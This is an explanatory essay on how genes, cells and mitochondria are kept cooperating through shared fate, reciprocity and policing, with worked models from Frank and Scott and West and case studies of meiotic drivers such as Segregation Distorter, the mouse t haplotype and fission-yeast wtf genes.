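# Shared fate, reciprocity and policing in the cooperation of genes and cells within organisms

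## Three ways to keep selfish parts cooperating

Many parts of an organism make copies of themselves. Genes and cells do, and so do mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Many plants and animals also house microbes that multiply inside them or on their roots. Natural selection acts on anything that copies itself and passes on its differences, so it acts on these parts as well as on the whole organism, and selection at the two levels can pull in opposite directions. *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Genomes, Cells, and Multicellular Organisms* (Lachmann and colleagues, 2003) gives the familiar example of cancer, in which a cell that divides faster than its neighbours spreads through the body, often at the body's expense.

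Most organisms nevertheless hold together most of the time, and biologists have three main explanations. The parts may be able to leave descendants only through the success of the whole (shared fate). They may interact repeatedly, each adjusting its behaviour to what the other did before (reciprocity). Or some parts may suppress the selfishness of others (policing). These terms don't imply motives. A selfish gene is a gene that raises its own transmission at the expense of other genes, and a cheater is a part that benefits from cooperation but contributes less than the others.

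### Gene copies, gametes and body cells

A typical plant or animal has two copies of each gene, one from its mother and one from its father. The two copies may be different versions, or alleles. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm (gametes), puts only one copy in each gamete, so the two copies compete for a place in it.

In many animals, cells can also compete to enter the germ line. Only germ cells give rise to gametes, while the body cells, or somatic cells, build gut, muscle and nerve and die with the animal. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank concludes that where the cells of one body differ genetically, a cell lineage can gain by getting into the germ line ahead of the others.

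### Why selection among the parts can ruin the whole

Frank described the simplest model he could find of this problem in an interview, Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019). Members of a group draw on a common resource. Each has a trait z, the effort it puts into competing with its neighbours, and z̄ is the group's average. Competing uses up what could have gone into reproduction, so the output of the group is 1 − z̄. A member's share of that output depends on how hard it competes relative to the average, z/z̄. Its fitness, meaning its reproductive success, is the product:

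w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄)

In a group of twenty where everyone competes at 0.2, each member has a fitness of 0.8. If one mutant competes at 0.4, the average rises to 0.21 and output falls to 0.79. The mutant takes 1.9 times an even share, so its fitness rises to about 1.5, while that of each other member falls to about 0.75. The mutant's offspring inherit the trait, and it spreads. Once every member competes at 0.4, each has a fitness of 0.6, less than the original 0.8, and a still more competitive mutant would again have the advantage. Frank calls this the tragedy of the commons, a phrase he took from Garrett Hardin's 1968 work on shared resources.

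How much a cheater gains also depends on the task. Lachmann and colleagues borrow an example from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in which several people row a boat. If each rower has two oars, one idler slows the boat a little, but if each paddles on only one side, an idler makes the boat go in circles and gets nowhere herself. Tasks of the second kind discourage cheating to some extent, since the cheater is among the first to suffer. Most tasks inside a body have many contributors, though, so the loss from one idler is small and shared by all.

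### Shared fate

If parts can leave descendants only through the whole, the mutant in the example above cannot use its gains to reproduce elsewhere. Lachmann and colleagues call this "shared fate" and equate it with partner permanence. Their extreme case is strictly asexual reproduction, where the genes of a lineage stay together permanently. The genes then all have the same reproductive success, so a mutation that harms the lineage harms its own prospects to the same degree.

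Most partnerships are looser. Lachmann and colleagues measure this by the probability that partners in one group will still be together a given number of generations later. For genes on different chromosomes of a sexual species, this probability is usually one half after one generation. How new partnerships form also matters. In vertical transmission, partners pass together from parent to offspring. In horizontal transmission, they come from different earlier associations, as when a microbe leaves one host and infects an unrelated one.

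Shared fate is usefully defined as the condition in which parts leave descendants only, or almost only, through the success of the whole they belong to. The length of time parts spend together is, by itself, a slightly misleading measure of shared fate. A microbe may spend its whole life in one host and still shed offspring that infect others, so it can profit from exploiting its host.

Even when no part can leave the group, two kinds of conflict can remain. First, Lachmann and colleagues note that in an asexual species, a piece of DNA that copies itself around the genome has no long-run conflict with its neighbours. Over a shorter period, however, selection can still favour faster copying that harms the organism. Second, conflict can arise when only some of the parts go on to the next generation. All the mitochondria in an animal depend on its survival, but if they are passed on only through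 eggs, they gain nothing from its sperm.

### Relatives and strangers

Parts can also benefit from each other's success because they carry the same gene variants. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely than chance two parts are to share them. It is 1 for members of a clone and 0 for random members of the population.

Under Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton worked out in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when rB > C, where r is the relatedness between the two, B is the gain in offspring to the one helped and C is the loss in offspring to the helper. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, applies the rule to a helper that raises siblings in place of its own young. Helping then spreads if B times the relatedness to siblings exceeds C times the relatedness to offspring. Bourke counts body cells as altruists in this sense, because they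 give up producing offspring of their own and support the germ cells. In a clone both relatednesses are 1, so selection favours a sterile cell's work if it yields more than one extra sibling cell for every offspring cell it forgoes.

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) criticize Hamilton's rule in *The evolution of eusociality*. They argue that relatedness is not the driving force behind insect societies with sterile workers, partly because such societies are rare even though vast numbers of species reproduce clonally or have other systems that raise relatedness. This is a good argument against relatedness as a sufficient cause, but a weaker one against Hamilton's rule, which also includes B and C. The rule predicts that clones with nothing to gain from helping will not help. In the interview with Reflections on Papers Past, Frank says that theorists in the 1980s already regarded the limits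 of kinship as the open problem of the field, because some highly cooperative groups are genetically mixed.

The biologist David Queller divided alliances into fraternal ones, which join relatives, and egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. Queller (2000), in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, uses animal bodies and insect colonies as fraternal examples and argues that high relatedness permitted both cooperation and the division between breeders and non-breeders. The standard egalitarian example is the cell with a nucleus and mitochondria, since the ancestors of the two were different organisms. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, relatives gain mainly from economies of scale, while unrelated partners gain mainly from complementary functions. Unrelated partners also need a change in how they reproduce, typically from horizontal to vertical transmission, before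 they have a common inheritance.

One alliance can be of both kinds. A mitochondrion can displace the other mitochondria in its cell but not the nucleus, so related mitochondria compete with each other while in partnership with an unrelated nucleus.

Biologists disagree about how much conflict there was to resolve when these alliances began. According to Bourke, Jacobus Boomsma holds that conflict played almost no part at the origin of bodies and of insect colonies with fixed castes, because relatedness to siblings equalled relatedness to offspring in both. Bourke agrees about bodies, since the first ones were small clones with hardly any mutations and their cells therefore had no conflicting interests. He disagrees about insect families, where a daughter may still gain by replacing the founding queen. But he adds that the cells of the first bodies could start without conflict because earlier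 evolution had already brought under control the selfish genes inside them and the conflict between nucleus and mitochondria. As bodies grew, mutation made their cells less alike.

### Reciprocity

Partners that share neither genes nor fate can still cooperate if each makes its help depend on the other's. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, Trivers (1971) built the first evolutionary model of this and showed how selection can work against cheaters that do not reciprocate. His examples were cleaning symbioses, bird warning cries, and human reciprocity.

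Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Indrikis Krams and colleagues that shows reciprocity in flycatchers, small birds that join their neighbours in attacking owls. The experimenters gave nesting pairs a choice between helping two neighbouring pairs that each had an owl nearby. One neighbouring pair had helped them earlier, and the other had refused. Of 32 nesting pairs, 30 attacked the owl near the earlier helpers, 2 stayed at their own nest, and none went to the pair that had refused.

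Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, and Hamilton expressed the logic as a game in 1981. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward), and if both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

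Repetition changes this. Let δ be the probability that there will be another round, which economists call the discount factor when it weights future payoffs in the same way. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

and a player who defects at once gets the temptation once and the punishment from then on:

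T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the extra payoff a defector gets in the round when it first defects. The denominator is the temptation payoff minus the punishment payoff. With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.5, which means two rounds on average, the two strategies earn an average of 6 each. At 0.9, the cooperator earns an average of 30 and the defector 14. At 0.2, the defector earns more, 5.25 to 3.75.

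The threshold depends on how players retaliate, and more forgiving retaliation requires a longer relationship. Under tit for tat, where a player copies the partner's last move, a cheater can alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn the temptation payoff T every second round. This is unprofitable only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds with the same payoffs.

Reciprocity requires a part to keep track of what its partner did. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, points out that models of reciprocity usually require individuals to be recognized and past interactions to be remembered, so he doubts that these models can explain how different kinds of replicating molecules combined into the first cells. Repeated interaction is necessary for reciprocity but not sufficient. If neither of two parts changes its behavior in response to the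 other's, they are not reciprocating, even if they stay together for a billion years.

### Policing

Frank still had to explain cooperation in groups whose members had low relatedness and no memory. He proposed that members might use some of their resources to repress competition within the group. Egbert Leigh had already recognized this principle in 1971 in fair meiosis, which gives the two copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Frank asked how a trait that uses its bearer's resources to benefit the whole group could begin to spread.

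His model adds a second trait to the first. A member still competes with intensity z, and now it also invests an amount a in policing; ā is the group's average investment. In the version of Frank's 2003 paper fitness is

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄].

The first factor is the vigour a member has left after policing and competing, where each unit of policing reduces vigour by c and each unit of competing reduces it by d. The second is the member's share of the group's resources. Policing protects a fraction ā of the resources from competition, and members share that fraction equally. They divide the remaining 1 − ā in proportion to how hard each competes. The third factor is the group's output, which falls as the competition that policing fails to repress increases.

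Without policing, and with no penalty for competing (d = 0), this reduces to the earlier model. The level at which competition stops escalating depends on relatedness. When a gene makes a member compete a little harder, its relatives in the group tend to have the gene too, so the group average rises by r times as much. For each unit of extra effort, the member's share then rises by a proportion (1 − r)/z, and the group's output falls by a proportion r/(1 − z). The two balance at z = 1 − r, where group output and each member's fitness both equal 1 − z = r.

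So the members of a clone show complete restraint and have a fitness of 1. Frank counts an individual as part of its own group, so r is 1/N in a group of N unrelated members. Twenty unrelated members compete at a level of 0.95 and have a fitness of 0.05, a twentieth of the maximum.

Now let a rare mutant appear that polices at level a while competing as hard as everyone else. The average policing in its group is ra, again because relatives share the gene. Its share of resources is an even one, so the second factor is 1, and its fitness comes to

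w = (1 − ca)[1 − (1 − ra)(1 − r)] = r(1 − ca)[1 + a(1 − r)].

Non-policing members of the population have a fitness of r. For small a, policing raises the group's output by a proportion a(1 − r) and costs the mutant a proportion ca. It spreads if 1 − r is greater than c, or

r < 1 − c.

If c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. At r = 0.25, members without policing have a fitness of 0.25. A mutant that puts a = 0.1 into policing has a fitness of 0.25 × 0.99 × 1.075, or about 0.266, so it spreads. At r = 0.95, members without policing have a fitness of 0.95. The same mutant has a fitness of 0.95 × 0.99 × 1.005, or about 0.945, and dies out. Such close relatives waste only 5 per cent of their output on competition, so policing recovers less than it uses up.

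Policing evolves more readily when relatedness is low, which surprises many people because policing benefits the group and they expect relatives to be the ones who do favours for the group. Low relatedness reduces one mutant's effect on its group, because fewer of its neighbours share the gene. But it also reduces the starting fitness by the same factor, r, so the two cancel in the algebra. Policing is therefore favoured when the fitness lost to it is less than the waste it prevents, 1 − r. In a nearly clonal body with r = 0.99, that loss must be below 0.01, so such a body should have only policing that uses little fitness.

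Frank's model relies on two strong simplifying assumptions, that the two traits vary independently and that mutations have small effects. He says that with large mutations, the model still identifies the main processes but does not fully describe how evolution would proceed.

Once policing has spread, it rises towards its maximum if competing carries no fitness penalty. The competitive trait, z, rises with it, because part of the effort now goes into escaping repression. In the original version, Frank finds that z climbs towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)], about 3.3 for r = 0.25 and c = 0.1. Without policing, a group that competes above 1 would have a negative output. Frank compares its members to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure is harmless at depth but bursts it at the surface. Suppressed parts can thus behave peacefully yet be more selfish in disposition than parts that were never policed.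 When competing does carry a fitness penalty, strong policing makes it wasteful and the trait tends to decline.

In Frank's model, policing benefits the whole group but uses only the policing member's resources, so within any one group a member that leaves policing to others does better. Policing survives because groups with more of it produce more, and because some of that extra output goes to the policing member and its relatives. Small differences in resources can greatly change how much each member polices. With c = 0.1, Frank calculates that if half of the members have 7.5 per cent more resources than average and half have 7.5 per cent less, the better-resourced half invests twice the average amount in policing and the other half invests nothing.

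Natural selection can also favour policing that doesn't increase the group's output. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and other workers find these eggs and eat them. Frank gives the relatedness of a worker to the queen's sons as 1/2 and to her sisters' sons as 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. If the queen has one mate, a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons, at 3/4, than to the queen's. If the queen has ten, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons falls to 0.3, so eating a sister's egg makes room for a closer relative, a son of the queen. Honeybee queens mate many times, which is consistent with this explanation.

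A host that controls its microbes may be in a weaker position. Frank observes that a host gains at once if it blocks a behaviour that harms it. If it only randomises which microbes get transmitted, so that competing no longer helps them, it benefits only after the microbes have evolved to compete less. Randomising therefore gives the individual host no immediate advantage for selection to favour.

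Policing here means suppressing the selfish behaviour of other parts in a way that benefits the actor or its relatives without the suppressed part giving anything in return. In reciprocity, by contrast, retaliation benefits the actor because its partner behaves better afterwards. Ågren, Davies and Foster's survey uses a broader term, enforcement, which covers policing, reciprocity and partner choice. Partner choice means directing resources to the more cooperative of several available partners.

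### Four questions for any alliance

These mechanisms look similar because each produces parts that do not cheat, and one alliance may use more than one of them. Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. **Can a part reproduce other than through the whole?** If it cannot, shared fate may explain most of the cooperation on its own. If it can, the size of the exit matters, since a rare escape puts much less strain on an alliance than a routine one.
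2. **Do the same partners meet again?** Reciprocity needs this, and the probability of another meeting has to clear a threshold set by the payoffs. Shared fate involves lasting partners as well, so a yes settles little.
3. **Does anything remember and respond to past conduct?** The memory need not be a brain's; any lasting trace of what a partner did will serve, provided that later treatment depends on it. A response may still be policing if the partner never gets the chance to improve.
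4. **Who pays for suppression and who gains?** A gain that reaches the actor through the target's later cooperation points to reciprocity. A gain through the group's output, or through the actor's relatives, points to policing. If the actor gains in neither way, the suppression is probably a by-product of something else.

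## Fair meiosis and the genes that break it

Meiosis usually gives the two copies of each gene an even chance of getting into an egg or a sperm, a rule called Mendel's law of segregation. Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, describes how the cell produces this result. It first copies its chromosomes. The maternal and paternal chromosomes of each pair then line up, break at the same point and swap pieces (crossing over). Finally, the cell divides twice, producing four cells, each with one chromosome from every pair.

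A heterozygote has two different alleles, A and a, at the same place on a pair of chromosomes. When meiosis is fair, half of its gametes carry A and half carry a, on average. A homozygote has two identical alleles, so all of its gametes carry the same allele whether or not meiosis is fair.

Crossing over also reshuffles genes along each chromosome, one form of recombination. Genes at opposite ends of a chromosome often end up in different gametes, while genes close together, called linked genes, tend to enter the same gamete.

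### Why fairness aligns the interests of genes

If meiosis is fair, an allele in a heterozygote is on average in half of the successful gametes. It can leave more copies only if the organism leaves more gametes, and that helps every other gene in the organism equally.

Okasha gives an example of an allele, A, that spreads by biasing meiosis even though it harms its carriers. Organisms of type aa leave 10 successful gametes, Aa organisms leave 9 and AA organisms leave 8, but 6 of the 9 gametes from an Aa organism carry A. While A is rare, almost every copy is in a heterozygote and leaves 6 copies, whereas each a in an aa organism leaves 5, so A spreads. Okasha says that the population settles at a mixture of the two alleles, but this doesn't follow from his numbers. Once A is common, each A in an AA organism leaves 4 copies, whereas each a in an Aa organism leaves only 3. A should therefore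 take over completely, and every organism would then leave 8 successful gametes instead of 10.

Genes elsewhere in the genome bear this loss and get nothing in return. In 1977 Egbert Leigh compared them to a parliament, in which the majority has a common interest in stopping "cabals" of a few genes that profit at the expense of the rest. Ilan Eshel showed in 1985 that selection favours a gene that restores fair meiosis if it is not linked to the driver, the allele that biases meiosis in its own favour. A gene closely linked to the driver usually enters the same gametes, so it gains by strengthening the bias.

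In Leigh's "parliament of genes", the number of genes unlinked to a driver matters because a mutation that suppresses the driver could arise at any of them. Recombination keeps that number high by leaving few genes that are reliably inherited with the driver.

Recombination can also disable some drivers directly. Many drivers consist of two neighbouring genes, one that destroys gametes and one that protects the gametes carrying it. If crossing over separates the two, the destructive gene ends up in unprotected gametes and destroys its own copies. Okasha credits David Haig and Alan Grafen with suggesting in 1991 that selection could favour genes on other chromosomes that break up such pairs, for example by raising the rate of crossing over.

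### The comparison with Harsanyi's veil of ignorance

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi imagined an observer who must choose between social arrangements without knowing which member of society they will be. If the observer has an equal chance of being anyone and maximizes expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. John Rawls later used the same device, the "veil of ignorance", to argue for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off.

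In Okasha's comparison, alleles take the place of people, and the possible sets of gametes take the place of social arrangements. Suppose that an Aa organism leaves two successful gametes. With fair meiosis the four possible results, AA, Aa, aA and aa, each have a probability of one quarter. The expected number of copies of A is

(2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1,

and the expected number for a is the same. If the organism left four gametes, both numbers would double. Both alleles therefore do best when total output is highest, and Okasha proves that ranking outcomes in this way always agrees with the ranking of Harsanyi's observer. To say that an allele prefers an outcome is shorthand for saying that natural selection would favour an allele that brought it about.

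The argument works better for genes than for people in one respect. Harsanyi had to assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's and that a gamble is worth the average of its prizes, and critics challenged both assumptions. Numbers of gene copies are easy to compare, and in a large population selection favours the highest expected number of copies, as long as chance affects each organism independently.

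The comparison with Harsanyi's argument fails in two places. First, an organism could align its alleles' interests by flipping a single coin and putting the winning allele into all its gametes, since each allele's expected number of copies would be the same as in real meiosis. In real meiosis, there is a separate flip for each gamete, and Okasha says he doesn't know why. Second, recombination has no clear counterpart in Harsanyi's argument. The biologist Mark Ridley had based the analogy on recombination, because shuffling makes it uncertain which other genes a gene will travel with. Okasha objects that Harsanyi's observer is uncertain about their own identity, and that uncertainty about other people's characteristics would not affect the observer's choice.

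The veil of ignorance also explains only what follows if meiosis is fair. Harsanyi could assume that his observer doesn't know who they are, but a mutation can remove a gene's "ignorance" by biasing meiosis, as the following cases show.

### Segregation Distorter in fruit flies

Segregation Distorter, or SD, is a variant of chromosome 2 in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main components. One is a partial duplicate of RanGAP, a gene involved in moving molecules into and out of the cell nucleus. The other is the duplicate's target, Responder, a stretch of DNA about 120 letters long. Ordinary chromosomes carry hundreds of copies of Responder or more.

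In a male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary chromosome, the protein from the duplicate gene disrupts developing sperm that carry a long block of Responder repeats. It does not disrupt sperm whose chromosome has 100 repeats or fewer. The SD chromosome has an insensitive Responder, so sperm that carry it survive, and without suppressors all of the male's offspring can inherit a strong SD chromosome.

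Crossing over between the two components could put the killer gene on a chromosome with a sensitive Responder, where it would destroy the sperm that carry it. SD chromosomes often have inversions, which are reversed segments of DNA that prevent crossing over with the ordinary chromosome. The inversions keep the two components together, along with other genes that strengthen the drive. But harmful mutations also remain in the inversions, because recombination can no longer remove them.

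### The mouse t haplotype

The t haplotype is a variant of about a third of mouse chromosome 17 that is inherited as a unit because of several inversions. A male with one t haplotype and one ordinary chromosome passes t to 90–100 per cent of his offspring, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026). Females pass it on at the normal rate.

The t haplotype contains several distorter genes and one responder gene. Developing sperm exchange proteins and RNA through connecting bridges, so the distorters' products affect all of them. *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa* traces the effect to SMOK, an enzyme that controls how sperm swim. The distorters disrupt its regulation, so sperm with the ordinary chromosome swim vigorously without making much forward progress. The responder makes an altered form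 of SMOK that stays inside the sperm carrying t and restores their forward movement.

A male mouse with one copy of the t haplotype still produces equal numbers of sperm with and without it. *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* reports that his t sperm swim no better than sperm from males without the haplotype. Its whole advantage comes from disabling the sperm that lack it. Two copies kill or sterilize the mouse, depending on the variant, which stops the haplotype from taking over. Presgraves and colleagues put the share of carriers in wild populations at between zero and about 30 per cent.

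### The wtf genes of fission yeast

Fission yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, makes spores by meiosis. Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues (2017), in *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers*, identified a gene, wtf4, that kills the spores that do not inherit it. The cell makes two RNA copies of the gene, a shorter one for a poison that reaches all the spores and a longer one for an antidote that only the spores with the gene make. The antidote binds to the poison and helps move it to a compartment of the cell where it is harmless.

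Since the instructions for poison and antidote overlap in a single gene, crossing over cannot easily separate them. Crossing over, the defence that Haig and Grafen proposed, works much better against a driver such as SD, whose parts lie on different arms of a chromosome. Genes that make only an antidote can still suppress a driver, because a spore with the right antidote survives even if it lacks the driver. De Carvalho, Jia and colleagues (2022) report in *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* that each sequenced strain of fission yeast contains 4 to 14 predicted wtf drivers and 9 to 17 related genes that make only an antidote.

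### Centromere drive in eggs

Female meiosis can be biased in a different way, because only one of the four products becomes an egg. The others are usually small polar bodies that leave no offspring. A chromosome is therefore more likely to be passed on if it moves towards the side of the cell that will become the egg. Cells pull chromosomes apart with fibres that attach to the centromere. Presgraves and colleagues describe centromeres in house mice and monkeyflowers with long blocks of repeated DNA that bias this attachment, making these centromeres more likely to end up in the egg.

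Maize has a related driver on chromosome 10, which encodes motor proteins that quickly pull repeat-rich regions called knobs towards the ends of the dividing cell. Heterozygous females pass the driving chromosome to about 70 to 83 per cent of their offspring. This need not destroy any gamete that would otherwise have been useful, but plants with two copies of the driver still produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen. Only about 6 per cent of maize lines carry it.

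### How common are suppressors?

SD is present in most fruit fly populations worldwide, but always at frequencies below 10 per cent. Flies could be resisting it by losing the Responder repeats or by suppressing the killer. To find out which, Chang and colleagues tested 90 inbred strains descended from wild flies in North Carolina.

The researchers first estimated the number of Responder repeats in each strain by three methods. Only two strains had so few repeats that their Responder appeared insensitive. They then crossed all the strains with flies carrying a strong SD chromosome from Madison, Wisconsin, and counted how many offspring of the resulting males inherited SD. Fair meiosis would give 50 per cent, and unsuppressed drive close to 100. Those two strains gave less than 56 per cent, as expected.

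The other 88 strains had sensitive Responders, but in 74 of them fewer than 90 per cent of the offspring inherited SD, which the researchers took as evidence of a suppressing factor. They repeated the crosses with males whose X chromosome came from a stock without suppressors. In 51 strains, the share of offspring inheriting SD was still below 90 per cent, which suggests dominant suppressors on other chromosomes or a less sensitive Responder. In 46 strains, drive was significantly weaker with the strain's own X than with the suppressor-free X, so these strains probably carry X-linked suppressors. None of the crosses gave evidence of a suppressor on the Y. The preprint's abstract reports suppressors in 52 of 90 strains, which matches none of these counts.

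Chang and colleagues traced one strong X-linked suppressor to a region containing 88 genes. Males with SD and this suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males with SD alone. This is good evidence that the suppressor rescues sperm and can give a net reproductive benefit wherever SD is present. The evidence that SD made suppressors so common is weaker. A population in Texas has many suppressors but no SD, and damage to many different genes can weaken the drive, so some suppressors may have spread for other reasons.

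Chang and colleagues suggest two reasons why Responder may persist, even though losing it would seem the simpler defence: flies without the repeats may be less fit, and the advantage of losing them shrinks once suppressors are common.

### When does suppression spread?

In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) turned Leigh's argument into a mathematical model of trait distorters, which are genes that raise their own transmission by shifting some trait of the organism away from its best value. One example is a gene on the X chromosome that makes a male father mostly daughters.

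A heterozygote passes the distorter to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, so meiosis is fair when t = 0 and every offspring inherits the distorter when t = 1. The organism loses a fraction c_trait of its offspring. Both t and c_trait rise with k, the strength of the distortion.

While the distorter is rare, almost all its carriers are heterozygotes. They have 1 − c_trait times the normal number of offspring, and they pass on the distorter 1 + t times as often as fair meiosis would. It spreads if (1 − c_trait)(1 + t) is greater than 1, which rearranges to

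c_trait < t(1 − c_trait).

Once every organism has two copies, the distorter no longer gains any transmission advantage, but every organism still bears the cost. Now suppose that a suppressor arises at an unlinked locus and silences the distorter completely, at a cost of c_sup. Organisms with the suppressor have a fitness of 1 − c_sup and the rest have 1 − c_trait. The suppressor spreads if

c_sup < c_trait.

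Scott and West illustrate this with c_sup = 0.15, t = 0.87k and c_trait = 0.9k^1.5. At k = 0.2, t is 0.174 and c_trait is about 0.080. The right-hand side of the first condition is 0.160, so the distorter spreads. A suppressor would reduce fitness by 0.15 to prevent a loss of about 0.080, so it does not spread. Every organism ends up with about 8 per cent fewer offspring.

At k = 0.4, t is 0.348 and c_trait is about 0.228. The distorter can still spread, because t(1 − c_trait) is 0.269, which is greater than c_trait. But a suppressor also spreads, because it lowers fitness by 0.15 and prevents a loss of 0.228. The distorter then loses its transmission advantage and disappears, and the trait returns to its best value. Suppressors start to spread when k passes about 0.30, where the distorter lowers fitness as much as the suppressor does.

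Suppression therefore limits the lasting damage to roughly the harm done by the suppressor. A limit of 15 per cent would still allow a lot of damage, but Scott and West argue that real suppressors usually do far less harm than that. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, for instance, the gene Nmy uses small RNAs to destroy the messenger RNA of a sex-ratio distorter called Dox, probably with negligible harm to the fly.

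Scott and West also argue that distorters tend to bring about their own suppression. A mutant that distorts the trait a little more will replace the original as long as its extra transmission outweighs the extra harm to its carriers. This pushes k towards a target, and if the target lies above the threshold for suppression, the distorter eventually disappears. In the example above, however, the target is about 0.301, just below the threshold of 0.303. A distorter that evolved by very small steps would therefore escape suppression and reduce its carriers' offspring by nearly 15 per cent. A larger mutation could take it past the threshold, and a suppressor that did less harm to its own carriers could lower the threshold enough for the distorter to be suppressed.

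### The size of the cabal

Suppressors may take a long time to arise, and new distorters may appear in the meantime. Scott and West therefore let both arise repeatedly. The cabal is the fraction θ of the genome that would gain from distorting a given trait in a given direction. If ρ_D and ρ_S are the rates at which each locus produces new distorters and new suppressors, the average distortion over time is approximately

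kθρ_D / [(1 − θ)ρ_S].

This applies to distorters strong enough to provoke suppression, and it assumes that genes spread quickly compared with the time between new mutations. Genome size cancels out because a larger genome has proportionally more places for both distorters and suppressors. A higher overall mutation rate also cancels out because it produces proportionally more of both.

Scott and West estimate that θ is about 0.001 for the genes on a fruit fly's Y chromosome, which would gain from a male-biased sex ratio. They estimate that it is 0.04 for the X chromosomes and cytoplasmic genes of human females, which would gain from a female-biased sex ratio. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per locus, a distorter with k = 0.4 gives an average distortion of about 0.0004 for the fruit fly genes and 0.017 for the human genes. The average distortion would be 0.4 if the cabal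 made up half the genome. Details such as genome size and the way distorters interact matter only when cabals are much larger than those usually found in nature.

The average distortion depends heavily on the ratio ρ_D/ρ_S. If suppressors of a particular distorter are a hundred times harder to produce than the distorter, the average distortion is a hundred times greater than if the two were equally easy to produce, as long as the approximation holds. A large majority does little to limit distortion if almost none of its members can produce an effective suppressor.

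Some real cases follow the model closely. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, describe the Paris driver, an X-linked distorter in *Drosophila simulans* that spread from southeast Africa as far as Egypt in about two decades. It left populations with a large excess of females. Suppressors on the Y and the other chromosomes followed within a few years and restored the normal sex ratio. Crosses between fly species sometimes reveal distorters that suppressors had masked.

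However, SD does not test this model. Scott and West point out that it gains by destroying rival sperm and does not need to distort any trait of the organism. If SD harms the fly in some other way, selection on SD favours reducing that harm, as does selection on the rest of the genome. The North Carolina survey supports Leigh's broader claim that unlinked genes can gain by suppressing a driver, but it provides little evidence about whether organisms' traits stay near their best values.

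### Drivers that have lasted

Several drivers have lasted for a very long time, although biologists long expected drivers to be short-lived. A suppressed driver has no advantage and decays by mutation. A driver that reaches every member of the population has no competing alleles left, so it also decays, unless it has already driven the population extinct.

The sex-ratio chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a North American woodland fly, is a variant of the X chromosome. Males that carry it father only daughters. Price and colleagues say that it is more than a million years old and that its frequencies in the United States have been stable for at least 80 years, ranging from about 30 per cent near the Mexican border to zero in Canada. Large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s found no suppressor, though they should have if one existed. Edvalson and Larracuente (2025), in *Consequences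 of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, also report no known suppressor in the United States.

Price and colleagues consider several explanations for why the driver remains unsuppressed. It seems harmful enough that selection would favour suppressing it. The species can evolve suppressors, since an isolated population in Colombia has suppressed a younger driver. Bad luck is possible but unlikely over so many generations in such a large population. They find it more plausible that the driver has become very hard to suppress. Its inversions lock together more than 2,100 genes, and it may have accumulated improvements during earlier rounds of suppression and escape. But this is speculative, and it doesn't explain why the improvements have survived after the suppressors they evaded disappeared.

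Without a suppressor, something else must stop the chromosome from taking over. Females with two copies have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. Males with the driver also transfer fewer sperm, so they father relatively few offspring when females mate with several males. Females mate with several males more often in the north, where the driver is rare. Modelling suggests that multiple mating alone could not keep the driver at a stable frequency, but that it could when combined with the lower fertility of females with two copies.

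The t haplotype seems similar. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* gives its age as 1.5 to 2 million years, and Price and colleagues say it shows no evidence of suppression. Carrying two copies is lethal or causes sterility, which keeps the haplotype from taking over. In both species, the driver remains active because its harmful effects keep it below fixation and nothing effectively suppresses it.

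The wtf genes have lasted much longer. De Carvalho and colleagues found relatives of them in three other species of fission yeast whose ancestors separated from that of *S. pombe* more than 100 million years ago. The sequences have diverged so far that the most similar pair between *S. pombe* and *S. octosporus* shares only 16 per cent of its amino acids, compared with an average of about 65 per cent for other matching genes. Yet some of the *S. octosporus* wtf genes cause drive. The positions of the genes on the chromosomes suggest that the common ancestor already had them.

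Individual wtf drivers probably do not last as long as the family, which appears to survive by producing new ones. Duplicating a gene is not enough to make a new driver, because the old gene's antidote also neutralizes the poison of an exact copy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers*, tested whether recombination could solve this problem. They joined parts of two wtf genes in four ways and put the results into baker's yeast. One combination made a poison that its own antidote neutralized but its parent genes' antidotes did not. A version of it showed no drive in fission yeast, the natural host, perhaps because the cells did not process its RNA correctly. The experiment therefore shows that recombination can create a new poison-antidote pair, but not yet that the pair works as a driver there.

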